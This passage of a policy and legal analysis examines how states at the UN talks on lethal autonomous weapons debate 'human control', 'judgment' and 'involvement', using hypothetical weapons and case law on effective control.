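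The American delegate replied that he appreciated the concern and proposed a new measure. According to the United Nations transcript, it would cover steps "to the extent feasible to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", or otherwise to monitor the weapon and intervene as IHL requires. He said it built on language the group had agreed in 2019. He also proposed that people neutralize or deactivate a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer serves the military purpose they activated it for.

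The United States considered three measures always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and limits on civilian harm. The qualifier "to the extent feasible" allows for differences in how thoroughly people can carry these out, but they must always do so. The United States said that intervention during the operation is sometimes not feasible at all. A missile defence system with seconds to react is an example.

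The American text was stricter than the draft in one respect. The draft asked that the people responsible for a weapon "can" limit its effects. The American delegate found this too weak, because the law requires people to actually limit the effects, not just to be able to. Pakistan had made the reverse complaint, that care is not enough if people lack the capacity to limit the effects, and both complaints seem right.

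Relying heavily on intervention also has practical drawbacks. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes operators who trust the machine too readily, tire during long periods of monitoring or cannot keep up with its speed. Limits that a commander sets earlier on area, time and targets may do more good than a last-minute override. However, the article presents this as human control, so it supports the American view of how people should supervise weapons more than the American preference for the word "judgment".

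The proposal partly addresses the critics' concern. Suppose again that the commander's drone is hunting armoured vehicles in a valley when families start to drive through. If she has a working link to the drone, the American measure would have her redirect it or call off the attack. If the enemy has jammed the link, or the drone never had one, she cannot feasibly intervene, and the families' safety depends on the limits she set at dawn. The directive's rule that a weapon must break off or ask for input helps if the drone runs out of time or strays from its area, but may not help if the drone is working within its limits and only the traffic has changed. Ireland's wording would have required her to keep some means of acting on the new facts, and an army that could not provide one would have had to choose a smaller area, a shorter mission or another weapon.

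## Why the United Kingdom and others speak of "involvement"

British ministers promised human control for years before "involvement" entered their policy. In January 2021 the UK Ministry of Defence (2021) wrote to Article 36 that its position had not changed. It said the operation of British weapons "will always be under human control" and that none would be capable of attacking a target without it. Lord Astor had told the House of Lords much the same in 2013.

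How much this promise ruled out depended on what the ministry meant by an autonomous weapon, and for years its definition was very narrow. According to Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018), it included only weapons "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". A drone that recognises tanks by their shape and attacks them does not understand intent, so it would not have counted, although it fits the expert group's description. Article 36 saw signs in 2018 that the ministry was becoming more flexible, and thought pressure from campaigners and members of parliament had probably helped.

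In June 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) introduced a new phrase, requiring "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The requirement therefore covers weapons that armies can already build. In an annex, the ministry called weapons without such involvement unacceptable, and said that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The ministry still presented its approach to responsible AI in terms of this policy in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

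The ministry kept the word "control", saying that involvement could mean supervision in real time, or control through limits that people set for a system beforehand. In 2024 the UK government's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* went further, stating that human involvement "must result in meaningful human control", enough to satisfy British policy, ethical principles and IHL. The UK Ministry of Defence's rulebook on military AI, *JSP 936*, similarly describes people exercising meaningful human control through context-appropriate involvement. British usage therefore treats involvement as the means of achieving control.

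This puts the UK closer to the campaigners than the word "involvement" suggests. Richard Moyes, who coined "meaningful human control", sat on the panel that advised the ministry on its ethical principles for AI, although the ministry noted that the panel had no part in its policy on autonomous weapons.

### Speed, variety and early limits

The ministry's most concrete reason for its approach was speed. It gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, which may need defences that open fire faster than a person could react. A missile at five times the speed of sound covers roughly 1.7 kilometres a second. If the ship's radar first detects it 30 kilometres away, the crew has

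30 km ÷ 1.7 km/s ≈ 18 s

before it hits, and an interceptor needs some of that time to reach it. The ministry argued that people can exert rigorous control over such a system without always supervising it in real time, and that insisting on supervision might needlessly limit its performance.

Another reason was that weapons and their uses vary. In 2024 the government said that the type and timing of human involvement should depend on a weapon's purpose, its surroundings, the threat, the time available and the risk that the system does not behave as intended, among other things. An officer may have ten minutes to confirm that a parked vehicle is a rocket launcher, but the crew of the ship has a few seconds. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who studied proposals for meaningful human control, similarly found that attempts to fit every weapon and every use into one formula are generally too permissive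 or too restrictive.

The ministry also objected to setting limits early in a weapon's development. It compared AI to electricity, saying that the planners of a large electrical system start with what the system should achieve and deal with safety through design, manufacture and use. Early limits on AI, it argued, would risk being arbitrary and soon out of date. The ministry acknowledged important differences between the two technologies. One that matters a good deal here is that electricity does not choose what a weapon hits.

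These are good reasons for the adjective "context-appropriate". They do not explain why "involvement" is a better noun than "control", because the ministry already counted limits set in advance as a form of control. A better argument for "involvement" is that many people shape a weapon before anyone launches it.

### From design to launch

The British government holds that humans must be involved at many points in a weapon's life. Its 2023 statement to the expert group, *UK Intervention*, describes a process that runs from the first concept through development, testing and legal review to the decision to deploy the weapon under a chain of command and rules of engagement (the orders that define when the military may use force).

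Suppose an army buys a drone to hunt mobile air-defence radars. Engineers decide which signals count as a match. Testers find that the drone sometimes mistakes an airport's radar for a military one, so the engineers change the software and lawyers approve the drone only for use well away from airports. Instructors teach operators about the weakness. A commander restricts the drone to one sector for one hour, and an operator launches it. All these people have affected what the drone might hit. If the testers had missed the fault, the drone might have struck an airport even if the commander had weighed the attack with great care.

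"Control" and "judgment" both focus on the commander and operator around the time of an attack. But some of the worst mistakes may be made much earlier, by people who never control the weapon in flight or weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The strongest case for "involvement", the broadest of the three words, is that it includes these people. It also covers work after the weapon enters service, when the British government wants users to report problems and developers to take account of changes in the weapon or in where armed forces use it. For example, if the airport installs a new type of radar, somebody has to find out whether the drone can still tell it apart from a target.

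A government can accept all this and still keep the word "control". Norway wrote in a draft paragraph of September 2026 that people may exercise control at different stages of a system's life cycle. Cameroon told the same meeting that human control should not be seen as only an act at the moment of launch.

The life-cycle argument can also shift attention too far from the attack. In its *Letter to the UK government*, Article 36 agreed that human-machine interaction matters throughout a weapon's life, but worried that the British view might concentrate control disproportionately in early research and development. Amoroso and Tamburrini considered a related Dutch approach too permissive. Under this approach, called the "wider loop", commanders exert meaningful human control when they plan an attack.

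The criticism is persuasive because designers plan for types of situation, while IHL also requires people to assess particular attacks. Testers can measure how often a drone confuses two kinds of radar, but they cannot know who will be near a radar when the drone attacks it. Testing can make a commander's assessment more reliable but cannot replace it.

### Measures of control

On 1 September 2026, the UK gave its fullest recent account of how these contributions fit together. Portugal had said that control must be inherently human. According to the United Nations transcript, the British delegate said she understood the concern, but that human mechanisms are just one part of a "broader set of controls" that compliance with IHL may require. She warned that by focusing too narrowly on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life, the experts might miss an important category of governance.

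In her account, the people whom the law addresses must judge the harm to civilians and the military advantage that they expect from an attack. They then put these judgments into effect through "measures of control", which apply to the weapon and to how and where armed forces use it. These measures include rules of engagement, which govern people, and software that keeps a drone in its assigned sector, which governs capabilities. The delegate suggested that the draft introduce the measures alongside judgment and list them in a later paragraph. Japan supported linking judgment to these measures because several states had complained that a determination alone was not enough.

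The idea has a practical advantage because the software limit works even when nobody is watching, and it would be odd to leave it out of an account of how people keep a weapon within the law. The delegate also said that maintaining human judgment was critical, so she was not proposing to rely on software alone. Belgium insisted at the same meeting that control cannot be a merely technical, procedural or systemic function detached from meaningful human judgment. On the British account, control is still tied to human judgment because the measures put somebody's judgment into effect.

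That reply works well for a limit that a commander sets for one attack, but less well for a safeguard that an engineer installed years earlier, because the engineer made no judgment about that attack. The commander would at least have to know about the safeguard and decide that it was good enough for the circumstances.

In this statement, the delegate used "measures of control" rather than "involvement". Like "involvement", the phrase covers testing, governance and technical limits, but it uses "control", the noun most delegates there preferred.

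### What Denmark and China mean by it

That same afternoon, Denmark used "involvement" to describe what the competing terms have in common. Its delegate said that IHL contains no explicit rule requiring human judgment and control, but that using an autonomous weapon lawfully always requires "some form of human involvement". Denmark could be flexible about the term as long as the text properly reflected this. It had supported "human judgment and control", was ready to accept the reverse order, and found Ireland's stricter proposal particularly promising.

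The broad word suits this purpose. Governments can easily defend the claim that some human involvement is always necessary, even for the ship with 18 seconds to react, whereas claiming that control is always necessary starts an argument about what counts as control. But the first claim is easy to defend partly because it leaves open how much people must do. Denmark said that the appropriate level depends heavily on context and does not necessarily require constant direct control.

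China argues for "control" as the core of the provision on the human role, but its proposals also use "involvement" in a narrower way. Mako explains in his Lieber Institute article that China divides autonomous weapons into two tiers. It would ban only weapons that are lethal, allow no human intervention, cannot be terminated, have indiscriminate effects and evolve in uncontrolled ways, so the ban would not cover a weapon that its users can switch off. States would regulate the remaining weapons to guarantee "appropriate" human involvement.

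Mako thinks that this leaves a lot of room for weapons that people supervise without approving each target. He also warns that accountability is harder to establish when a highly autonomous weapon needs only "appropriate" human involvement. Under British policy, any weapon without appropriate human involvement is unacceptable, whereas China's scheme uses the same term to set a condition on weapons that fall outside its ban.

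### Involvement in name only

Taken literally, "involvement" requires very little, since people design, buy and switch on every weapon. The strictness of the British phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" depends on "context-appropriate", and the British government decides what is appropriate for its own weapons. In 2024 it defined fully autonomous weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. As long as the government considers its own arrangements appropriate, its assurance that it has no such weapons can hardly be wrong under this definition.

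In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the government's recognition that there is a line states should not cross, but complained that the policy lacked detail. A few months later, the government was asked, in a question included in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), how it planned to elaborate the concept to guide officers on which weapons and uses were acceptable.

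In September 2026 delegates raised a similar worry about "indirect" control. Bangladesh said the term should not allow human involvement to become "merely remote or procedural". It wanted people to determine that using the weapon would be lawful, based on the expected effects and the circumstances of the attack. Nigeria feared nominal involvement and wanted any control to be enough for people to make an informed judgment.

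The draft allowed substantial changes to a weapon's mission if a human carried them out or authorised them. Belgium's delegate pointed out that a weapon might propose a change to someone working for the manufacturer, who then approves it. That person would be involved in the change but have no part in the operation, so Belgium proposed to specify "a human operating the system".

The British government replies to such worries that accountability stays with identifiable people. In its 2023 statement, it said that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and that trained operators and commanders at every level are accountable once a weapon is deployed. It added in 2024 that the life-cycle approach does not shift command accountability onto developers. Instead, the specification given to developers must ensure that users can rely on the weapon in a way that supports accountability. Those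 who decide to use the weapon must learn in training how to use it, what effect to expect and that they remain accountable for that effect. On this view, approval from the manufacturer's employee would not relieve the commander of responsibility.

Holding the commander accountable is a good answer to the fear that responsibility will disappear among hundreds of contributors. It only partly answers the fear that human involvement will be nominal, because a commander can be accountable for an outcome she could not have prevented. If the testers miss the drone's fault, the drone may still hit the airport even if she follows every instruction. British policy makes clear that she must answer for the attack, but this protects the people at the airport only if it also leads someone to act beforehand.

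Under the 2022 policy, the "duty holder", a person who manages activities that could put lives at risk, should not accept responsibility for a system unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to its risks. This gives the duty holder a reason to refuse a badly tested drone before it reaches the commander. The 2024 submission likewise requires qualified people to exercise judgment to "influence, direct or limit" what an autonomous system does. Both requirements use "control" or "judgment" to specify what the people involved must be able to do. A treaty that adopted "involvement" without these requirements would leave out most of what makes the British policy demanding.

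## Whether the words permit different weapons

If the choice of word changes what armed forces may field, a duty of "judgment" should allow some weapons that a duty of "control" forbids. Applying the words to particular weapons is one way to test this. UNIDIR took a similar approach to the law in a field manual for delegates to the expert group. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), the manual contains realistic scenarios in the air, on land and at sea, with questions to guide states' legal analysis.

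The difficulty is that governments mean different things by each word. A fair test therefore needs a strict and a loose reading of each.

| Word | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A person supervises the weapon in real time and can stop it before it strikes | People set limits for the weapon beforehand, in whatever form their state chooses |
| Judgment | A person assesses each attack in its actual circumstances, and again if they change | Somebody considers the likely effects in good faith before activating the weapon |
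| Involvement | The people running the operation direct or limit what the weapon does | Somebody takes part at some stage of the weapon's life |

Sri Lanka came closest to the strict reading of "control" when it asked for continuous oversight. The loose reading combines Australia's view that preset parameters can count as control with Russia's view that each state should decide on the forms and methods of control.

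Both readings of "judgment" came up on the morning of 1 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. Switzerland said people must always assess whether a use would comply with IHL in the circumstances, and Austria wanted the text to mention reassessment explicitly. Czechia said people may also exercise judgment during legal review, testing and preparation, not only right before each engagement. But it added that indirect control must not let people hand the legal judgment to another autonomous system. Software may classify an object as a tank, but people must decide under what conditions the weapon may attack tanks and whether to use it in a given operation.

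There is less evidence on "involvement" because fewer states use the word. The strict reading follows the British requirement that involvement result in meaningful human control. No government defends the loose reading, but several fear it. In Belgium's example, a manufacturer's employee approves a change of mission, which would satisfy the loose reading.

### Direct and indirect control

The two readings of "control" differ mainly over whether indirect control, through limits set beforehand, counts. People can combine it with direct control, for instance by confining a drone to a valley and keeping a radio link in case civilians appear. According to the United Nations transcript, the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, an observer at the talks, said in September 2026 that it wanted the text to refer to measures before "and/or" during use, because the two are not mutually exclusive.

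The chair's September proposal accepted both kinds of control "provided" that people determined that the weapon's use would comply with IHL. Israel objected to this condition. The chair explained that he had added it to make clear that indirect control is permissible only if people have made this determination.

New Zealand and Pakistan thought the condition might have the opposite effect. New Zealand's delegate said readers could think a finding of compliance is enough, and proposed that the use be "carried out in compliance" with the law. Pakistan blamed the word "provided", because the condition is met once somebody has made the determination, which could then become a substitute for control. For example, an officer might sign a statement at noon that a weapon will act lawfully for the rest of the day. On the reading Pakistan feared, her signature would meet the requirement even if nobody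 could restrain the weapon afterwards.

Indirect control can therefore mean anything from tight technical limits to a signed form. Germany looked for something in between. It liked Ireland's demand that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment, but suggested dropping the words "throughout the operation of the system" because they might imply constant direct control. Many supporters of "control" take a similar position. They want more than a signed form but don't require anyone to watch the weapon all the time.

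### Five weapons

The table applies the six readings to five weapons. "Yes" means the human role is enough under that reading, although the weapon may still break other rules. The verdicts are inferences from the readings, and no government has issued them.

| Weapon | Control, strict | Control, loose | Judgment, strict | Judgment, loose | Involvement, strict | Involvement, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
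| Ship's gun on automatic against missiles | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone that flies its last kilometre alone to a target an operator chose | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-radar munition that searches 100 square kilometres for two hours | No | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Border system left on for months to engage people | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Swarm that changes its own target list | No | Depends | No | Depends | No | Yes |

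The ship's crew cannot stop a burst within seconds, so a strict reading of "control" forbids the gun. But if an officer switches it to automatic for a particular raid after checking the sky for civilian aircraft, she has assessed that attack, which satisfies a strict reading of "judgment". The swarm meets the loose readings of "control" and "judgment" only if people decided beforehand which changes it may make. It meets the loose reading of "involvement" if somebody designed it.

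The drone produces an odd result. At 100 kilometres an hour it covers the last kilometre in

1,000 m ÷ 28 m/s ≈ 36 s

and if the enemy is jamming the link, the operator cannot stop it during that time. Strict control therefore forbids it, even though she picked out the target and saw its surroundings less than a minute earlier. Under the expert group's description, the drone is not even an autonomous weapon, because a person determined the specific target. Norway's delegate gave two examples of such targets, an enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate and a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road.

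Brazil objected that this exclusion could exempt a weapon merely because somebody has specified the target, even if the operators know nothing about the circumstances in which the weapon will strike. An example would be a drone that spends a day searching a city for one licence plate. A strict requirement of judgment would forbid that drone, because nobody has assessed the street where it finds the car.

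### The anti-radar munition

Suppose the munition flies over an area of 100 square kilometres, such as a square with sides of 10 kilometres, searching for the signal of a military air-defence radar. It dives at the first match. It has no link to its operators, and it destroys itself after two hours if it finds no match.

Strict control forbids this weapon because nobody can supervise or stop it. Loose control allows it, since people have limited the type of target, the area and the time. Strict involvement allows it because the people who run the operation set those limits themselves. Loose judgment allows it if the commander considered in good faith which radars might be in the square and whom a strike might harm.

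Strict judgment is harder to apply. The commander has to assess the attack in its actual circumstances, but she does not know which radar the munition will find, or when. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour crosses the square in ten minutes, so people who were outside the area at launch may be next to the radar when the munition arrives. If the radar is on a lorry, its crew may have parked it beside a clinic. Strict judgment therefore permits the munition in an empty desert, where her assessment at launch probably holds for every radar in the square for the full two hours, but not on the edge of a town, where that assessment could be out of date within minutes.

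### The border system

Suppose a government mounts guns on towers along its border. Sensors detect anyone who enters a strip of land, and the guns fire without a guard approving the shot. The guards switch the system on in spring and leave it on until autumn.

Read strictly, "control", "judgment" and "involvement" all forbid the system, because nobody supervises the guns, nobody assesses whether the person in the strip is a soldier or a lost child, and the guards take no part in the operation after the first day. Read loosely, all three allow it, because the strip is a geographical limit, an official may have concluded in good faith that only enemy infiltrators would enter it, and many people took part in building the system. The result is the same for all three words when states read them equally strictly, and changing the strictness reverses it.

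The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives better reasons to reject this system than any of the three words does. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking IHL, since a fighter may be wounded or surrendering. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and a last resort, and a sensor that detects a person cannot establish either. The ICRC therefore proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This would rule out the border guns regardless of how much judgment the guards exercised.

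### How much depends on the word

If the strict and loose readings of one word differ more than two words do when states read both equally strictly, then the word alone does not decide what a military may field. To compare the gaps, count one point for each weapon on which the verdict changes between "No" and "Yes", and half a point where it changes to or from "Depends". Going from strict to loose "control" changes the verdicts by

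1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + ½ = 4½ points

out of a possible five. For "judgment" and "involvement" the figure is 2 points each.

When states read the words strictly, "control" and "involvement" differ by 3 points, the largest gap between any two words. "Control" and "judgment" differ by 2½ points, and "judgment" and "involvement" by only half a point. When states read the words loosely, no two differ by more than half a point.

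The gap between strict and loose readings of "control" is larger than any gap between words, so a government that accepts the word has not yet said much about its weapons. But strict control is further from strict judgment (2½ points) than strict judgment is from loose judgment (2 points). A government that expects others to read "control" as constant supervision therefore has reason to resist the word, and Israel's concern about this reading is reasonable.

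Few states read "control" that way. Norway's reading is more typical of the supporters. Whenever the law calls for a judgment, people must be able to apply the outcome to the weapon. This would allow the ship's gun and the drone, forbid the border guns and the swarm, and leave the anti-radar munition dependent on where the army uses it. A strict reading of "judgment" gives the same results. On Norway's reading, then, the two words do not differ, while the strict and loose readings of each word still differ by 2 points.

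The count is crude because it gives equal weight to five hand-picked weapons. It is more useful for finding the weapons for which the three words still lead to different results. The main one is the anti-radar munition, for which the strict readings of the three words give three different results. The choice of word is most likely to matter for weapons like this, which search for a type of target for some time without a link to their operators. For the ship's gun and the drone, only strict control gives a different result from the other readings. For the swarm, loose involvement gives a different result from loose control and loose judgment.

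### Limits that distinguish the weapons better

The experts also discussed more concrete requirements. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 listed measures through which states should ensure human judgment and control. They included limits on the types of targets, the duration and the geographical scope of an operation. The draft would also have kept a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time. And people were to be able to deactivate the weapon in good time, or it had to be able to destroy or disable itself. (There was also a limit on the number of engagements, which the chair later deleted.)

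The ship's gun fits all of these if it fires only at fast incoming objects in one sector while the raid lasts, and if the crew can switch it off. The anti-radar munition fits them too, but a critic could challenge its specific limits on time and area. A lawyer who considers two hours and 100 square kilometres excessive near a town can propose 20 minutes and 10 square kilometres, but it is much harder to propose a similarly specific change to a requirement for appropriate judgment.

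The border system has an off switch, so it satisfies the measure on deactivation, but it does poorly on the others because it runs for months and targets people. The December draft would also have confined autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", which would seem to exclude people as targets. That restriction was gone by September 2026. The ICRC asked for a narrower limit, to objects that are military by nature.

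The rule on changes of mission applies most directly to the swarm. Suppose an army sends the swarm to attack tanks, but it finds none and adds fuel lorries to its list of targets. Under the September version of the rule, a human would have to carry out or authorise any substantial change of this kind. Italy supported the rule because it limits systems that keep learning after activation and could alter what people have entered.

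Governments disagreed about how far this rule should go. Turkey argued that a weapon must retain some autonomy to finish its mission or defend itself when the enemy disrupts its communications. It suggested that a human could instead authorise the use of the modified system. India asked what separates a substantial change from a minor one. New Zealand wanted the rule to say "materially modified" so that it would cover small changes with real effects. For example, the swarm may hit many more tractors if its confidence threshold for attacking a suspected tank is lowered from 95 to 80 percent, even though only one number has changed.

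Israel would have prohibited only changes that violate IHL. Its delegate pointed out that a system may update itself lawfully within limits that people have already set. But the law already forbids violations, so Israel's version would add little. The rule is useful because it makes a person check the new target list before the swarm acts on it.

States also doubted that deactivation is always possible. India called deactivation a feature of a weapon's design and said that people cannot always switch a weapon off in time. China noted that some small systems deactivate automatically once disconnected, and wanted states to build in such capabilities "as needed". Because the anti-radar munition has no communications link, a strict rule would at least require it to disable itself.

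The draft's concrete limits also had a weakness, because they contained no numbers. The ICRC itself said that the measures set no maximum area or time. A government could tell its border guards to switch the guns off after six months and claim that it had limited the duration. The measures are clear only where they exclude something altogether, such as changes of mission that no human has authorised. Elsewhere they only identify the points for states to argue about, though this is still more guidance than "control", "judgment" or "involvement" provides.

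### Requirements or examples

Even the rule on changes of mission excludes nothing if states may ignore it, and in September 2026 the delegates could not agree whether the measures were requirements or examples.

The ICRC, which treats all the measures as required, pointed out that some of them required only that users "can" do certain things. Ireland warned that if the list became illustrative, the text would merely restate IHL. Egypt noted that the chair's version did not specify who had to take the measures and had no verb of obligation. It wanted the text to name states and use "shall" or "should ensure", because otherwise the list would read as a set of options.

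Israel called the measures "practical tools" for specific circumstances and proposed that they "can include, where appropriate," the items on the list. India said that a state might implement only one or two of them. Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances, and Canada did not consider them cumulative obligations. All four argued that the right measures depend on the weapon and its surroundings. Sri Lanka replied that armed forces could easily cite the operational context to lower the standard. Stop Killer Robots suggested that the level of judgment and control should always be the same, namely sufficient, while the measures for achieving it may vary. Under this approach, someone must still decide what level is sufficient.

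The United States preferred a longer list of measures that support compliance, from which states could choose, because states have different legal obligations and implement them differently. It said a list of measures that are always necessary would have to be shorter and tied to the rules on attacks. The American delegate doubted that the measures on mission changes and deactivation would always be necessary. This objection has some merit for deactivation, given Finland's observation that every weapon has a point of no return. It is weaker for mission changes, because an army that cannot reach its swarm can still program it beforehand to keep to its original mission.

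The chair tried to avoid making the measures either mandatory or optional. His September version dropped verbs such as "must" and "should" and said that the measures "include, inter alia" the listed items. Norway called this clever because it made the measures neither. Pakistan preferred a mandatory list but would keep the chair's wording as long as the list did not become optional. South Korea and Turkey welcomed the wording because they read the items as examples.

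The clause's position in the draft was also a clue to its force. The chair had moved the requirement of judgment and control from the part on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The move suits states that want the text to add to IHL, but Czechia, Australia and others still denied that control and judgment are a separate legal standard.

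The report the group adopted that week includes measures on control and human judgment. However, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes that the report no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The ICRC had called adequate predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful. Their omission matters whichever of the three words a rule uses, because a commander who cannot predict what a munition will mistake for a radar can neither judge the attack properly nor set useful limits.

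According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said on the last day that it understood even the provisions containing "must" to apply to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. It also said that the text does not preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. A swarm could qualify if its commander had approved a broad enough list of possible targets in advance. A binding rule that a human must approve each new type of target would prohibit such a swarm, whether the treaty used "control", "judgment" or "involvement".

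## What "control" means in the law of responsibility

International lawyers used "control" as a technical term long before the debate over autonomous weapons. Courts ask who had control when they decide whether a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group, or a commander for the crimes of subordinates. A government lawyer who finds "human control" in a draft might reasonably wonder whether the phrase will later help a claimant or a prosecutor. "Judgment" instead suggests the standard by which courts assess a commander's decisions, which allows for honest mistakes.

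### Armed groups that a state supports

In the 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, to hold the United States responsible for everything the contras did. The court refused in 1986. It found the United States responsible for its own support, but attributed the contras' acts to it only in certain instances, where it had taken part or given directions. Lawyers call this test "effective control". The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, describes the case in its articles on state responsibility.

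The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) used a looser test in 1999, in its appeal judgment against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. The judges had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was an international conflict, which it would be if Yugoslavia controlled the Bosnian Serb forces. They required only "overall control", which a state has if, besides financing and equipping a group, it helps plan and supervise the group's military operations.

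The two tests can give different results. Suppose a government arms a militia and helps plan its campaign, but the militia's leaders decide on their own to shell a village. The government has overall control of the militia but not effective control of the shelling.

The ICJ kept to the stricter test, effective control, in its 2007 ruling on the genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed over 7,000 men in July 1995. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* records that Yugoslavia gave these forces considerable military and financial support and paid some of their officers. The court still did not attribute the massacres to Yugoslavia, because nobody had proved that it instructed the forces or had effective control over them "in respect of each operation in which the alleged violations occurred". Cassese's *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the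 ICJ Judgment* (2007) reports that the court found overall control "unpersuasive" as a test of attribution, but thought it might be usable for classifying a conflict.

Under the Commission's Article 8, a group's conduct counts as the state's if the group acts "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of," that state. The article does not define how much control is enough, and its commentary leaves that to be assessed case by case.

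The Srebrenica case also gives lawyers good reason to distinguish "control" from "influence". In 1993 the ICJ ordered Belgrade to ensure that groups subject to its "control, direction or influence" did not commit genocide. The judges later called the word "influence" particularly revealing, because it covered groups whose acts they could not attribute to the state. Belgrade had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and did not use it, so it was responsible for failing to prevent the genocide, though not for committing it.

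### A state's own soldiers

These tests matter little when a state's own army fires the weapon. Under the Commission's Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including its army, is an act of the state, so nobody has to prove that the government controlled the particular operation. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible even when its soldiers exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

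An attack is attributable to the state even if the weapon chose the target, because the soldiers who programmed and launched the weapon acted for the state, and a claimant can rely on their conduct. Whether a treaty uses "control" or "judgment" therefore makes no difference to attribution.

Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if the conduct is both attributable to it and a breach of one of its obligations. When an army uses an autonomous weapon, attribution is easy to establish, but a breach may be hard to establish. A new duty of control would affect the question of breach by giving claimants another obligation to invoke.

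Control could still matter to a state's responsibility for an autonomous weapon in two situations. One is a malfunction. Article 23 excuses a state if an unforeseen event "beyond the control of the State" makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. A government whose drone has veered into a village might try this defence, but the article excludes it if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if the state assumed the risk. A state that launches a weapon knowing it may behave unpredictably has arguably assumed that risk, and a duty of control would weaken the defence further.

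The other case is a weapon that someone else operates. Suppose a state gives a militia anti-radar drones but keeps a remote switch that can stop any of them. If the militia then attacks an airport, a claimant might argue that the switch gave the state effective control of the operation. The argument is untested and not especially strong, since Article 8 concerns control over the people who carry out the attack. It would give suppliers a reason to be wary of keeping such a switch, but much less reason to object to the word "control" in a rule for their own armed forces.

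### A commander's power over subordinates

"Effective control" has another meaning in criminal law. The leading case concerned Čelebići, a camp in Bosnia where Bosnian Serb detainees were victims of serious crimes. Prosecutors charged Zejnil Delalić as a superior of the guards. The trial judges acquitted him because he lacked sufficient command and control over the camp, according to the ICTY summary of the appeal.

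The prosecutors argued on appeal that influence should be enough. The judges disagreed, although they accepted that a superior's authority may be indirect as well as direct, as the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR) explains. They held in 2001 that effective control is a "material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct", however the superior exercises it. The definition appears in *Superior responsibility*, part of a case-law database run by IRMCT, the body that took over the tribunal's remaining work.

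The threshold can be high. Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician, had great influence in central Bosnia and at times issued military orders. But his trial judges found that he lacked effective control over the Bosnian Croat forces, according to a digest of international criminal law published by the Case Matrix Network. His involvement in military affairs was therefore not enough to make him responsible as a superior.

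Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, applies the same idea to commanders. The forces that commit the crimes must be under the commander's effective command and control, or effective authority and control. The commander must have known about the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances. The commander must also have failed to take a necessary and reasonable step "within his or her power" to prevent or repress the crimes or to report them to the authorities. The Case Matrix Network lists evidence that could prove this requirement.

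The words "within his or her power" protect commanders who could do little. The Case Matrix Network notes that in the case of Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader, the Yugoslavia tribunal described reasonable measures as those within a superior's material powers. In 2018 a majority of the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. They held that the trial judges had not properly considered the limits he faced as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country.

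A treaty that requires control over weapons would not change the test for command responsibility, which is about control over subordinates who commit crimes. A drone cannot commit a crime or be punished for one. A colonel may have effective control over the lieutenant who launches a drone even if neither of them can steer it, and may lack effective control over a mutinous lieutenant who is steering a drone by hand. Command responsibility therefore gives governments no reason to fear that a rule requiring "control" over weapons would expose commanders to more prosecutions, even though commanders answer only for what they had the power to prevent.

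The claim that governments avoid "control" because of these doctrines is therefore only an inference. The United States, Israel, Australia and Czechia objected on 1 September 2026 to treating control as a separate rule, but none gave the tests of attribution or command responsibility as a reason. Spain came closest to raising the issue. According to the United Nations transcript for that morning, its delegate said that some delegations interpret "control" and "effective control" differently, but did not say whether this referred to the legal tests.

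Scholarship also does not show that governments reject the word "control" because of the legal tests of effective and overall control. In his Lieber Institute article, Zamani compares "meaningful human control" with those tests to make a different point. He argues that applying a structural standard to decisions on the battlefield is like using a test of state responsibility to decide whether an individual aided a crime.

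Silence is weak evidence, since governments seldom say they are worried about being sued. But Australia's position counts somewhat against the theory. That afternoon its delegate supported a reference to the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict, partly because it would cover the law of state responsibility. A government that wanted to keep this law from applying to autonomous weapons would be unlikely to recommend the phrase for that reason.

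### When a lawful launch kills civilians

The example of the commander who sends a drone to hunt armoured vehicles in a valley shows what a duty of control would add. In this example, the launch at dawn is lawful. Her reports are reliable, the valley is empty, and she has no reason to expect anyone to enter it during the six hours. At half past nine, the drone mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle and kills the family on its trailer.

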